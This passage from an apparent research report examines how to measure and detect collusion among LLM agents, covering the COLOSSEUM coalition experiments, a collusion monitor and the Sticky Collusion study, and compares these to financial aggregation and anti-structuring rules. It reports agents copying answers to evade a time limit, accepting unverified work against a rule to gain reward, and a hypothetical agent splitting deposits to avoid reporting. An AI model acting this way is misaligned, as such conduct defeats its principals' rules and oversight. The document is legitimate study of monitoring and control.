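Riedl and Rosas propose calling a group's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They object that the word's common use, for a group doing something its members could not do alone, is too vague to dispute. A researcher who claims emergence should state what counts as a part of the system, which outcome and time lag the test uses, and what baseline it has to beat. To claim that something caused the synergy, the researcher should vary that thing at random, as the guessing game did with its instructions.

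An obvious objection is that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents because the number of terms grows so quickly. The guessing game analysis therefore uses pairs and triples. Researchers also disagree about how to define redundancy, and simpler statistics need less data. Riedl and Rosas reply that they want to clarify which simpler statistics mix up redundancy and synergy, not replace them.

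This standard is useful for claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts, but coordination can escape a limit without meeting the standard. When one of OpenAI's agents copied an answer that another had left on a wiki, both ended up with the same information. This redundancy was enough to get around a time limit, and a search for synergy alone could miss it.

### A baseline with the answer built in

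The wiki posts also show how easily a comparison with shuffled data can go wrong. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether edits to the same page came close together in time because different agents were responding to each other. The program collected pairs of nearby edits, counted those made by two different agents, and compared that count with the count after shuffling the agents' names. The first result looked like strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005).

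The result was an artifact of an earlier step that had removed every pair in which both edits came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore counted as coordination, and no shuffle could produce a higher count. Murtuza noticed the error only because the two totals were identical. With the error fixed, the test showed that agents' edits clustered with their own earlier edits rather than with other agents' (p < 0.001).

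The agents were nevertheless coordinating. When Murtuza searched the text for words they used to pass on answers and ask for help, 4,320 edits matched, almost a third of the total. The timing test probably missed this because an agent can use an answer hours after another posts it, and reading a page leaves no edit. Even a correct baseline therefore doesn't help if the agents coordinate through actions that aren't recorded.

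### Regret and coalition advantage

The guessing game shows whether agents' moves fit together, but not whether anyone is worse off as a result. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures that loss directly. Its agents share a task such as dividing up software tickets, scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. Each task has a known score for the whole group. The agents discuss the task in a common channel, then each makes its choices. In the main test, two randomly chosen agents also get a private channel.

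The researchers calculate three quantities:

- **Overall regret** is the best score the group could have achieved minus the score it got.
- **An agent's own regret** is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, with everyone else's fixed, minus what it earned.
- **Coalition advantage** is the average regret of the agents outside the private channel minus the average regret of those in it.

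Suppose four agents each take one of five jobs, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. An agent that picks a job someone else has taken earns nothing. Agents 1 and 2 have a private channel.

| What happens | Points for agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total | Overall regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents take the four best jobs | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 talk the others out of the 6-point job | 10, 8, 4, 2 | 24 | 4 | 3 |
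| Agents 1 and 2 plan to take the best jobs, but choose badly | 4, 2, 10, 8 | 24 | 4 | −3 |

In the second case, the 6-point job is still free. Agent 3 could have earned 2 more points by taking it, and agent 4 could have earned 4 more, so their average regret is 3. Agents 1 and 2 could not have done better, so the coalition advantage is 3 − 0 = 3. In the third case, the positions are reversed.

The first case has a coalition advantage of zero even if agents 1 and 2 used their private channel to reserve the two best jobs. They earn 18 of the 28 points, but the group loses no points overall, and neither of the other agents could do better by choosing differently. The measure suits a principal who cares about the total, but an outsider who wanted a fair share of the good jobs would need a different measure.

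Overall regret can also fail to reveal a careful coalition. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the group's score. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, overall regret was about as low as with honest agents, but the coalition usually gained an advantage.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

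The main experiment tested nineteen models on the ticket task under three conditions. In the control, the two agents had no private channel. In the second condition, they had one, and in the third, they were also told to maximize their joint reward. A separate model, GPT-5.4, rated how collusive the messages looked on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
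|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues call the effect of the channel alone "unprompted collusion" and write that most models show a propensity for it. Eleven of the nineteen models showed an increase, but about half would do so by chance if the channel had no effect. The average change across all the models is a fairer test. Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the experiment did not detect a gain. The judge score showed a clear increase of 0.51 points (interval 0.35 to 0.71).

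GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. When the researchers extended its test from 10 to 50 random set-ups, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its advantage was already high in the first test, which makes a positive result more likely, and they call the finding exploratory.

Some agents talked like colluders but didn't act like them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2, for instance, followed the instruction to plan together but gained little from it. The coalition did hardly any better when the researchers let it choose before everyone else, although better tickets were available, so the problem was not simply that other agents had taken the best tickets first. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) recounts an older finding by Lowe and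 co-authors that may be relevant here, that a message can reveal something about its sender without changing what the receiver does.

### Is "unprompted collusion" a fair name?

The word "unprompted" is defensible. The agents had the same instructions as in the control, the researchers chose the pair at random, and nothing hinted that the private channel was for scheming. Any change was therefore an effect of adding the channel.

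The term "collusion" is harder to defend. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a private message in which one agent claims a poster-copying job because the job suits its skills, suggests another job for the other agent, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" Duplicates cost the whole group points, so the task calls for this division of labor. The agents could have posted the same message in the common channel without anyone objecting.

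The judge's scoring may add to the problem. One of its three scales gives 4 points out of 5 for "explicit coalition coordination / secrecy", a description that could seem to fit any plan two agents make in a private channel. Three people rated 36 conversations on the same scales, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. That agreement doesn't show that the behavior in the messages hurt anyone.

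The experiment also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of secrecy. A useful control would give the pair an extra channel that everyone else could read. If the judge's scores rose just as much with that channel, secrecy would not explain the rise.

The appendix describes the result as mainly "attempted, communication-level collusion". Even "attempted" implies an aim that the poster message doesn't show. "Unprompted private coordination" would describe most of the evidence better. Under this report's definition, such coordination is collusion if it works against the interest or intent of whoever set the task, and only the exploratory result for GPT-4.1 mini suggests that it did.

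The name matters because a monitor based on it would interrupt useful work. Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the private channel and reports suspicious plans to the whole group. Among agents told to favor their coalition, the monitor cut the coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 (p = 0.014). But it is instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which job, whatever the effect on others, so it would probably have reported the poster agents too.

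### When the reward stops or a partner leaves

A principal who finds real collusion might try to stop it by removing the reward behind it or replacing one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether these remedies work. It uses a game by Shi et al. in which two agents each check a piece of code and then judge whether the other did its check correctly. The rule is to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long and a message holds at most 200, so the complete log never arrives and an honest agent must always reject.

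The reward, however, favors accepting work even without the log. An agent earns 10 points when it accepts correct work or rejects incorrect work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model tested in this game did its own task correctly about 87% of the time. Without the log, accepting therefore earns 0.87 × 10 = 8.7 points on average, and rejecting earns 1.3. The agents follow the rule at first, but they keep learning that their rejections were "wrong" and eventually begin to accept.

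Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in the same episode twice, then saved their histories, collecting 15 from each of three models. Cahyono then resumed every history several times with one thing changed, to compare each pair with itself. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
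|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents' memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

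Stopping the reward had little effect on two of the models, and its effect on GPT-6-Luna varied across histories. Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted together. The reward was therefore needed to start the behavior, but the agents' memories could keep it going. Cahyono deleted only part of each model's memory, either the messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts, and the behavior continued in eight of the nine cases.

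The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because they show only that the two agents never accepted together. The newcomer always rejected, but the agent that stayed kept accepting unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well, even when it ran on a different model. In 69 of the 90 runs with a different model, the pair had accepted together at least twice within five episodes.

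When two trees have different principals, one principal's remedy may therefore not last. The operator of tree A can erase its own agent's memory but not that of the agent in tree B. If both agents still have a reason to break the rule, the behavior can return once A's new agent has learned it.

It is less clear that the agents were colluding in the sense of acting together. GPT-6-Luna's pairs never made an explicit agreement. When Cahyono told the remaining agents in these pairs that their partners were new, they accepted unverified work in 106 of 146 verdicts, compared with 107 of 146 when not told. In another test, agents that had been accepting each other's work refused in all 60 cases to lie to an auditor to protect their partner. Each agent seems to have concluded by itself that a summary was good enough, and Cahyono also thinks this belief doesn't depend on the partner. The record alone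 can't show whether two agents share a bad habit or have made a deal.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once complete logs could be sent, the agents read them and missed only 2 of the 135 cases of faulty work that Cahyono had planted. Training can also help. When Luo and colleagues rewarded a model for basing its verdicts on evidence, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. Both remedies require someone to know which rule the agents are breaking and why. Cahyono tested just one kind of game, mostly with code, and used only pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes, which may make the behavior look more persistent than it usually is.

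### What the measures would need across trees

In all these experiments, one researcher held every agent's record, but with two trees, each operator has only the record of its own tree. The operators can't just exchange summaries, as the coin example shows. Tree A's record is a string of random heads and tails, and so is tree B's. Each summary looks the same whether B tosses independently or always copies A. To tell the difference, someone has to line up the two series of actions round by round. The guessing game has clear rounds, but agents in separate trees act at irregular times, so the operators would also need matching clocks and would have to decide how long a response may take.

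A baseline has to show what the same agents would do without coordinating. This is hard when two trees run on the same model, because they may react alike to the same news or price change. Shuffling the records would remove this similarity along with any real coordination, so the comparison could wrongly suggest that the trees were working together. Cahyono had a related problem in two trial markets. Fresh agents did not start at competitive prices, so there was no honest behavior to compare the others with.

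Rerunning the agents is a better approach where possible. The operator of tree A could restore its agent to a saved point, replace what came from tree B with neutral material, and see whether the agent acts differently. The operator would need to know which of its agent's inputs came from B, but would not need access to B's records. A difference would show that B had influenced A's agent, though not that the two had agreed on anything.

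Regret also requires a written common objective. The firm's $800 rule could serve as one, because both managers answer to the firm. But when two trees trade allowances, both tasks get done and each principal may be better off by its own standard. The principals have no joint score to measure regret against unless they, or someone with authority over both, define one that includes the purpose of the limits.

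Nakamura and colleagues also knew which agents formed the coalition. An investigator usually doesn't, and testing every possible group creates false alarms. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the message board in July could form about 719,000 different pairs. A test with a 5% error rate would flag about 36,000 of those pairs even if none had coordinated. Testing groups of three would create even more false alarms, because there are about 287 million possible groups.

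Most of these experiments also used teams of identical models, which may make coordination look easier than it would be between models from different companies. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites Hayler and co-authors, who found that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. The newcomers in Cahyono's experiment still coordinated with partners from other companies, probably because the models only had to respond to the same reward, not understand each other.

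## Position limits and trades between linked accounts

An investigator who doesn't know which agents work together may have to test hundreds of thousands of pairs. Financial regulators have a similar problem with traders who use several accounts. They therefore apply many limits to a person rather than to each account, and use further rules to decide which accounts count as that person's.

Commodity markets have some of the most detailed rules of this kind. A futures contract is a commitment to buy or sell a fixed amount of a commodity such as corn or gold on a later date at a price agreed now. A trader who has committed to buy is "long", and one who has committed to sell is "short". A trader with a very large position can move the price, or gain control of the supply when the contracts come due. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United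 States, therefore caps the number of contracts that one person may hold or control.

CME Group runs several large futures exchanges, and its notice *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025) lists some of the limits. A trader may hold at most 6,000 gold contracts in the "spot month", the final period before a contract expires. For live cattle, the spot-month limit falls from 600 contracts to 300 and then to 200 as expiry approaches.

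Unlike an agent's $500 budget, these caps limit what a trader holds at any moment of the day, so selling contracts frees up room. They also apply to the net position, so a trader who is long 62,000 contracts and short 1,000 counts as long 61,000. Businesses that use futures to protect themselves against price changes, such as a mill that will need wheat, can get permission to hold more.

### Which accounts count as one

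The aggregation rule is section 150.4 of the CFTC's regulations. According to eCFR's *Limits on Positions*, the government's online copy of the rules, it was still in force in August 2026. It adds accounts together on any of four grounds:

- One person controls the trading in them, directly or indirectly.
- One person owns at least 10% of each.
- The people behind them act under "an expressed or implied agreement or understanding".
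- One person holds or controls them, and they follow "substantially identical trading strategies".

Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and three accounts are each long 400. Together they hold 1,200, but whether anyone has broken the limit depends on how the accounts are connected.

| Connection between the three accounts | Total that counts against one person | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three owners trade separately | 400 | Kept |
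| Two owners have an agreement, the third trades alone | 800 | Kept |
| All three owners have an agreement | 1,200 | Exceeded by 200 |
| One trader controls all three | 1,200 | Exceeded by 200 |
| One investor owns 10% of each, with no exemption | 1,200 | Exceeded by 200 |
| One trader controls all three, but one account is short 400 | 400 | Kept |

The investor with 10% of each account has an economic interest in only 120 contracts but must count all 1,200. With 9% of each, ownership alone would not require the investor to count any. The 10% threshold is crude, but an official can apply it using a list of shareholders. Control and agreement are harder to establish because they depend on what people did.

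An agreement doesn't have to be in writing. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Hunt* (1979), a federal appeals court considered the soybean trades of a Texas oil family. Each person could hold up to 3 million bushels, but two brothers, several of their children and a family company together held about 23 million. The court inferred from the family's conduct that they had acted together, so it counted their positions as one. The wording of such rules varies. Under the definition for large positions in US government bonds in FindLaw's *Definitions*, people count as one only if they "intentionally act together".

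The rule does not limit the total held by traders who act independently. Ten of them can each hold 1,000 contracts, or 10,000 combined, without breaking the limit. This is true even if they all bought because they saw the price rise, since responding to public information is not an agreement, as with the pricing agents.

### What it takes to count as separate

A company that owns 10% or more of another can avoid aggregation if the two trade independently. The rule spells out what this means:

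- Neither company knows the other's trading decisions.
- Their trading systems are independent, and each company developed its own.
- Written procedures and separate premises keep each company from seeing the other's trades.
- They share no employees who control trading decisions.
- No risk-management system shows one company's trades or strategy to the people who control the other's trading.

An inspector can check most of these conditions without showing that the companies coordinated. But an owner may not know what its subsidiary does, so the conditions apply to the extent that the owner "is aware or should be aware" of the subsidiary's activities. CFTC staff explain in *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017) that an owner "should be aware" if it can in effect control the subsidiary or routinely has access to the relevant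 information.

A second exemption covers funds and other institutions that hire outside managers. An institution can leave a manager's positions out of its own total if the manager trades without day-to-day direction and knows nothing of the other managers' decisions. Each manager must still keep its own overall position within the limit.

This exemption does not apply in the spot month if the contract ends in physical delivery. The institution must then add up its managers' positions even if they never coordinated. The rule doesn't give a reason, but it is probably that supplies are limited when delivery is close, so a large total can do harm however it came about. The same reasoning could apply to agents. If a database breaks after 30 changes in an hour, it breaks whether or not the agents that made them knew of each other.

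Regulators have largely stopped applying the "substantially identical trading strategies" test, the one that comes closest to describing two copies of one AI model. Industry groups complained to the CFTC in 2017 that it had never defined the phrase, so funds could not tell whether they were complying. CFTC staff responded that they would not recommend action under this part of the rule unless someone willfully used such accounts to evade the limits. They renewed this position in July 2025, and it will last until the CFTC adopts a new rule, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025).

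CFTC staff also relaxed the requirement that firms file a notice when they claim certain exemptions. A firm now has to file only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then has five business days to do it. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that firms were not submitting these notices as of spring 2026. So a firm can decide for itself that it qualifies, and the CFTC may not find out until someone notices a large position.

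Exchanges can notice a large position because the firms that settle trades report it daily once it passes a certain size. Some contracts also have an "accountability level", which a trader may exceed without breaking a rule. If a trader does, the exchange can ask for an explanation and order the trader to stop adding to the position or reduce it. This gives exchanges an option between a ban and no limit at all. But it works only for positions the exchange can see, and positions spread across several venues or lenders are harder to add up.

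### Trades that leave nobody with a position

Linked accounts can trade with each other without breaching position limits, because neither account needs to end up holding anything. In a wash trade, the same owner is on both sides, so ownership doesn't really change. In a matched order, two parties arrange to place buy and sell orders of about the same size at about the same time and price. Both practices can make a market look busier than it is, which may attract other traders or create a price that someone else relies on.

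The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans wash sales and matched orders in shares if their purpose is to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading. For a matched order, the person placing it must also know that the opposite order has been or will be placed. The Commodity Exchange Act bans wash sales in futures.

Suppose account A sells ten contracts to account B and buys them back five seconds later. If they do this 20 times, the exchange records 40 trades and a volume of 400 contracts, but both accounts end where they started. Surveillance looks for several signs of this:

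- **Timing.** On an open exchange, a stranger could take either order, so the two accounts have to place theirs almost simultaneously. Orders that repeatedly arrive within a fraction of a second of each other are therefore suspicious.
- **Offsetting quantities.** Each account has bought 200 contracts and sold 200, so it has traded heavily without changing its position.
- **Repeated counterparties.** If A had 50 equally active accounts to trade with, it would meet B in about 2 of every 100 trades by chance. Meeting B in 40 of 100 would be very hard to explain that way.

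Three or more accounts can trade in a ring so that no pair trades twice. For example, A sells ten contracts to B, B sells ten to C, and C sells ten back to A. The exchange records 30 contracts of volume, but nobody's position has changed. An analyst can look for such rings by drawing a network with accounts as points and trades as arrows, then checking it for closed loops.

These patterns also have innocent causes. Market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell, often trade with one another and end the day with almost no position. The comparison with chance assumes that any two accounts are equally likely to trade with each other, which is rarely true. So investigators usually also look for shared owners, shared funding or messages between the traders.

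### Two programs at Coinbase

A CFTC case against the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, settled in March 2021 for $6.5 million, shows what can happen when the linked traders are programs.

Between January 2015 and September 2018, Coinbase ran at least two automated trading programs, Hedger and Replicator, on its own exchange, then called GDAX. The programs had separate purposes, but their orders sometimes matched, so Coinbase's accounts traded with each other. Coinbase disclosed in the exchange's rules that it traded there, but not that it used more than one program and several accounts.

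Coinbase published these trades on its website and made the data available to services that compile cryptocurrency prices and indexes. The CFTC found that the data could have given a false picture of how much trading there was. It held that Coinbase had been reckless in delivering false, misleading or inaccurate reports, but it did not find that anyone had built the programs to trade with each other.

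The order also dealt with a former Coinbase employee who, over six weeks in 2016, deliberately placed buy and sell orders for the cryptocurrency Litecoin that matched each other. The CFTC treated these as wash trades and a deceptive scheme, and held Coinbase responsible for the employee's actions.

The CFTC based its finding about the employee on the employee's intent to match the orders. For the programs, it relied instead on what Coinbase had told the market, and recklessness was enough. If Coinbase had not published the data, the CFTC would have needed another basis for holding it responsible for the programs' trades.

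A rule for stockbrokers addresses accidental matches more directly. In 2014 FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, accepted that a firm's orders may sometimes trade against each other unintentionally. But it required firms to have procedures to review their trading for patterns of such trades from a single algorithm or related ones, and to prevent those patterns. FINRA therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the trades. It presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit of a firm's system of controls.

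### Cash kept under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer could try to avoid this by splitting a deposit, so the rule in FindLaw's *Aggregation* treats several transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Banks total cash paid in and cash taken out separately. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution.

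If someone deposits $6,000 at one branch of a bank in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, a bank that knows of both deposits must report the $11,000 total. Neither deposit has to be reported if they go to two different banks or if the customer waits a day between them.

The ban on structuring covers these cases. Under the definition in QuickCEN's *31 CFR 1010.100(xx) General Definitions*, a person can structure transactions alone or with others, in any amount, at any number of institutions and over any number of days. It is an offense if the person acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. GovInfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* also makes it an offense to help someone else do it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity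 involving more than $100,000 in a year.

A shop that deposits its $9,000 takings every evening commits no offense, but someone who splits $18,000 into two $9,000 deposits to avoid a report does, even if the money was earned legally. The bank's records could be identical in both cases. Aggregation works when one institution can see the total, but otherwise the law relies on proof of intent.

*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned how much the government had to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report the cash payment but could accept a cashier's check instead. It provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. When Ratzlaf learned that banks also had to file reports, he bought checks for less than $10,000 each, each from a different bank.

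Ratzlaf had clearly meant to avoid the reports, but the Supreme Court ruled for him because the penalty then applied only to "willful" violations and the government had not been required to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. Later that year, Congress added a separate penalty for structuring, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must now show that a person meant to evade a report, but not that the person knew that doing so was a crime.

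The ban on structured transactions remains in force, and the matching regulation appears in eCFR's *Structured transactions*, current to August 2026. Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000. A House committee sent the bill to the full House in March (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 1799*, 2026). In July, lawmakers of both parties were still pressing the Treasury to raise the threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

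One reason is the number of reports. Institutions filed about 21.5 million in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers summarized by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cites a 2024 finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of reports. A low threshold makes splitting more work, but most of the reports it produces concern ordinary business. An operator that lowered the limit on each agent to catch coalitions would probably have the same problem.

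### When no human intended the coordination

None of these rules was written for AI agents, but some would work well for agents that share a principal. The firm with the $800 rule controls both trees, so a control test would count their orders together even if no one had planned to avoid the signature. Position limits likewise prohibit holding too many contracts, whatever the reason.

The conditions for independence may be even more useful. OpenAI's runs shared a server, so they would have failed a requirement to keep each side from getting data about the other. Checking for this before the runs began could have found the problem.

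The agreement test is harder to apply when the AI agents have different principals. Suppose two firms each hold 600 contracts through AI agents in a market with a limit of 1,000, and the agents agree by message to act together. Neither firm's staff know about the messages. The rule covers "persons" who act under an agreement, and "persons" includes individuals and companies. The Commodity Exchange Act attributes the acts of a firm's officials, agents and other persons to the firm if they act within the scope of their role. If a court extended this to software, the messages could count as an agreement between the firms. If it did not, a firm could hold a larger position through AI agents than through employees who did the same thing. If the AI agents had only watched each other's trades, the test would probably not apply, whether or not the court extended attribution to software.

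Rules that depend on purpose are also hard to apply when an AI agent evades a limit that no person meant to evade. Courts have found intent behind automated trading by looking at the person who ordered the program. Michael Coscia, whom a jury convicted in 2015, used software that placed large orders and canceled them almost at once to mislead other traders. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the orders to act as a decoy. A language model may find a way around a rule without any such request. Suppose a manager tells an agent to deposit the company's cash with as little paperwork as possible. The agent reads about the $10,000 reporting threshold and splits the deposits among several banks. The ban applies to a person who meant to avoid the reports, and the manager never thought about them.

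The agent might state the purpose plainly in its reasoning, as OpenAI's agents often did. This would help an investigator understand what happened, but it wouldn't show that the manager shared the purpose. That changes if the manager reads the reasoning and lets the agent continue. A test that requires actual knowledge could therefore give principals a reason not to read their agents' logs.

The CFTC's "should be aware" standard would remove much of this incentive, because a principal can usually control its agent and has access to the logs. The casino version of the cash rule, in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, would also reduce it somewhat. A casino counts as knowing about a set of transactions if an owner, officer, director or employee learns of them on the job, including from the casino's books and records. It is unclear whether the casino would also count as knowing about transactions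 that only an AI agent noticed.

All these rules also depend on knowing who the owner is. Banks and brokers must identify their customers, but many websites and services that agents use don't have to, so one person could start trees under several names. Control of an agent also has no obvious equivalent of a 10% stake, because the user chooses the task, another company may run the harness, and a third supplies the model.

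The model's developer is the hardest of these to classify. If one model chooses trades for thousands of customers, the developer might seem to control their trading "indirectly". The customers' combined positions would then count against a single limit and far exceed it, even though most of them had done nothing wrong and had never heard of each other. If the developer doesn't count, thousands of accounts can make the same trade at the same moment, for the same reason, and each will still count as a separate trader under the rule.

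## Archegos and the consolidated audit trail

One person controlled all of Archegos Capital Management's trades, so any test for linked accounts would have counted them together, but nobody had all the figures. Archegos was a family office, a private firm that invests one family's money, owned by Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. It placed its largest bets through at least ten banks and brokers. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*, each could see little or nothing of what Archegos held elsewhere. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, the banks and brokers allegedly lost more than $10 billion in total.

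Archegos faced a separate limit at each bank but no limit on its total across the banks, unlike the two trees under the firm's $800 rule.

### Large positions on a small deposit

Archegos mostly used total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gain in a share's price and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. The client never owns the share. The bank usually buys it so that any gain covers what the bank owes the client.

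The client only has to put down part of the share's value as a deposit, called margin. According to JD Supra's account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) complaint, $100 of Archegos's money could support up to $1,000 of shares. At that ratio, a 10% fall in price wipes out the deposit. The bank therefore demands more money as the price falls (a margin call). If the client can't pay, the bank ends the swap and sells the shares.

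The same ratio lets a position grow quickly when prices rise. If $1,000 of shares gains 10%, the client has made $100, which is enough margin for another $1,000 of shares. If the client is large enough, buying those shares pushes the price up again. According to SEC figures reported by Caproasia, Archegos had $1.5 billion in assets in March 2020 and $160 billion of exposure a year later.

Other investors couldn't see this happening. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed American company generally has to disclose it, but Archegos's swaps didn't count as ownership. Prosecutors said Hwang usually bought shares in a company until his position approached 5% and then switched to swaps, Financial Advisor reported. Archegos's positions in some companies came to more than half of all the shares.

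### What each bank could see

A bank that knows only its own position can't tell how long selling it would take. Suppose the market can absorb $200 million of a company's shares a day without much effect on the price. A bank that holds $400 million of them for a client expects to need two days, and sets the margin accordingly. If four other banks each hold the same amount for the same client, all five will have to sell when the client defaults, and their combined $2 billion would take ten days.

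The banks could ask Archegos about its other positions, but the SEC alleged that it gave many of them false answers about the size of its positions, how concentrated they were and how easily it could sell them, in order to get more trading capacity (summarized in Securities Lawyer 101, 2022). The CFTC similarly alleged that Archegos led the banks to believe its portfolio was far less risky than it was (FX News Group, *CFTC amends its complaint against Archegos*).

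In March 2021 shares in several of the companies, including ViacomCBS, fell sharply. According to Governance for Stakeholders' *Archegos, Arche-Went* (2023), the banks then made margin calls, Archegos could not raise enough cash, and the banks had to sell the positions. Each sale pushed prices lower and added to the losses of any bank that had not yet sold.

A Manhattan jury convicted Hwang of fraud in July 2024. The Associated Press's *Billionaire hedge funder sipped a drink as he was found criminally responsible* (2024) put shareholders' losses at $100 billion. According to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*, the judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison in November 2024 and Archegos's chief financial officer to eight years in January 2025. In December 2025, while serving his sentence, Hwang asked the court to cancel the order to repay victims on the grounds that the judge's clerk had accepted a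 job with a law firm that represents Morgan Stanley, one of the banks.

### Limits that a bank set and didn't enforce

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, roughly half of the banks' total losses. Its board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the firm's 2021 report attributes the loss mostly to how the bank handled its own limits.

Credit Suisse's systems had identified the risks, but the unit that dealt with Archegos "systematically ignored" them, according to the report, quoted by Bloomberg. Days before the collapse, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos. *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021) quotes the finding that both the business side and the risk department had failed to control "limit excesses". The bank had also agreed to lower margins. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos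 disaster* describes a business that feared losing the client more than the risks it brought, and whose two co-heads each thought the other was in charge.

*Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* (Hetzner, 2021) reports that senior management was unaware of the bank's own exposure to Archegos right up to the collapse. Secrecy between banks did not cause this. If the $160 billion total had been divided evenly among ten banks, each would have had $16 billion, which should have alarmed any of them even without knowing about the other nine.

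None of the banks could see Archegos's total position, so the lack of that information can't explain why Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street rivals. Part of the difference may come from the order in which the banks sold, since those that sold early got better prices at the expense of the rest. But the $2.4 billion would have reduced Credit Suisse's loss whatever the others did.

Even strict enforcement at every bank would not have limited the total, because Archegos could have gone to another bank, just as a coalition of agents can add another tree. A bank that asked for more margin also risked losing the client to a competitor that asked for less. Each bank could have fixed its own enforcement, but none could have worked out the total without the other banks' figures or an honest answer from Archegos.

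New rules have dealt with part of the second problem. According to CSFME, a financial research center, the United States did not require reports on swaps like Archegos's at the time, but firms have had to report them to data repositories since November 8, 2021. Regulators can use these reports to add up a client's positions, but the client's other banks can't. In December 2021 the SEC also proposed requiring anyone with a very large position in such swaps to disclose it publicly. That would have warned the banks too, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

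### The flash crash and a record of every order

US regulators had begun work on a common record of stock trades more than ten years earlier. On May 6, 2010, US stock prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. This became known as the flash crash. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish a full account. They traced the fall to an automated program that had sold 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a single large investor. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large deceptive orders on the day of the crash.

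At the time, no single record followed an order from one exchange to another. Investigators had to combine data from many sources, a process that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls slow, complex and prone to error. The SEC proposed a common record 20 days after the crash, ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build one in 2012, and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA reported the consolidated audit trail complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

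The audit trail records each stage of an order for shares or listed options, such as a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares through a broker.

1. The broker reports the order under a number of its own.
2. It sends 600 shares' worth to an exchange and 400 to another firm, and reports both.
3. The exchange and the other firm report what they received, under their own numbers.
4. The exchange reports a trade for the 600. The customer cancels the rest, and the other firm reports the cancellation.
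5. A central database matches the sender's and receiver's reports at each handover and gives the whole chain one number.

An investigator can then follow the order from the customer to the trade and the cancellation. The cancellations help to expose decoy orders.

The database links customers across brokers in a similar way. Each broker converts a customer's tax number into a code and sends the code instead of the number. The system then turns the code into a customer ID. The same tax number always produces the same ID, so orders that one person places through three brokers all carry the same ID.

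Regulators also use several older or narrower records, and each leaves something out.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
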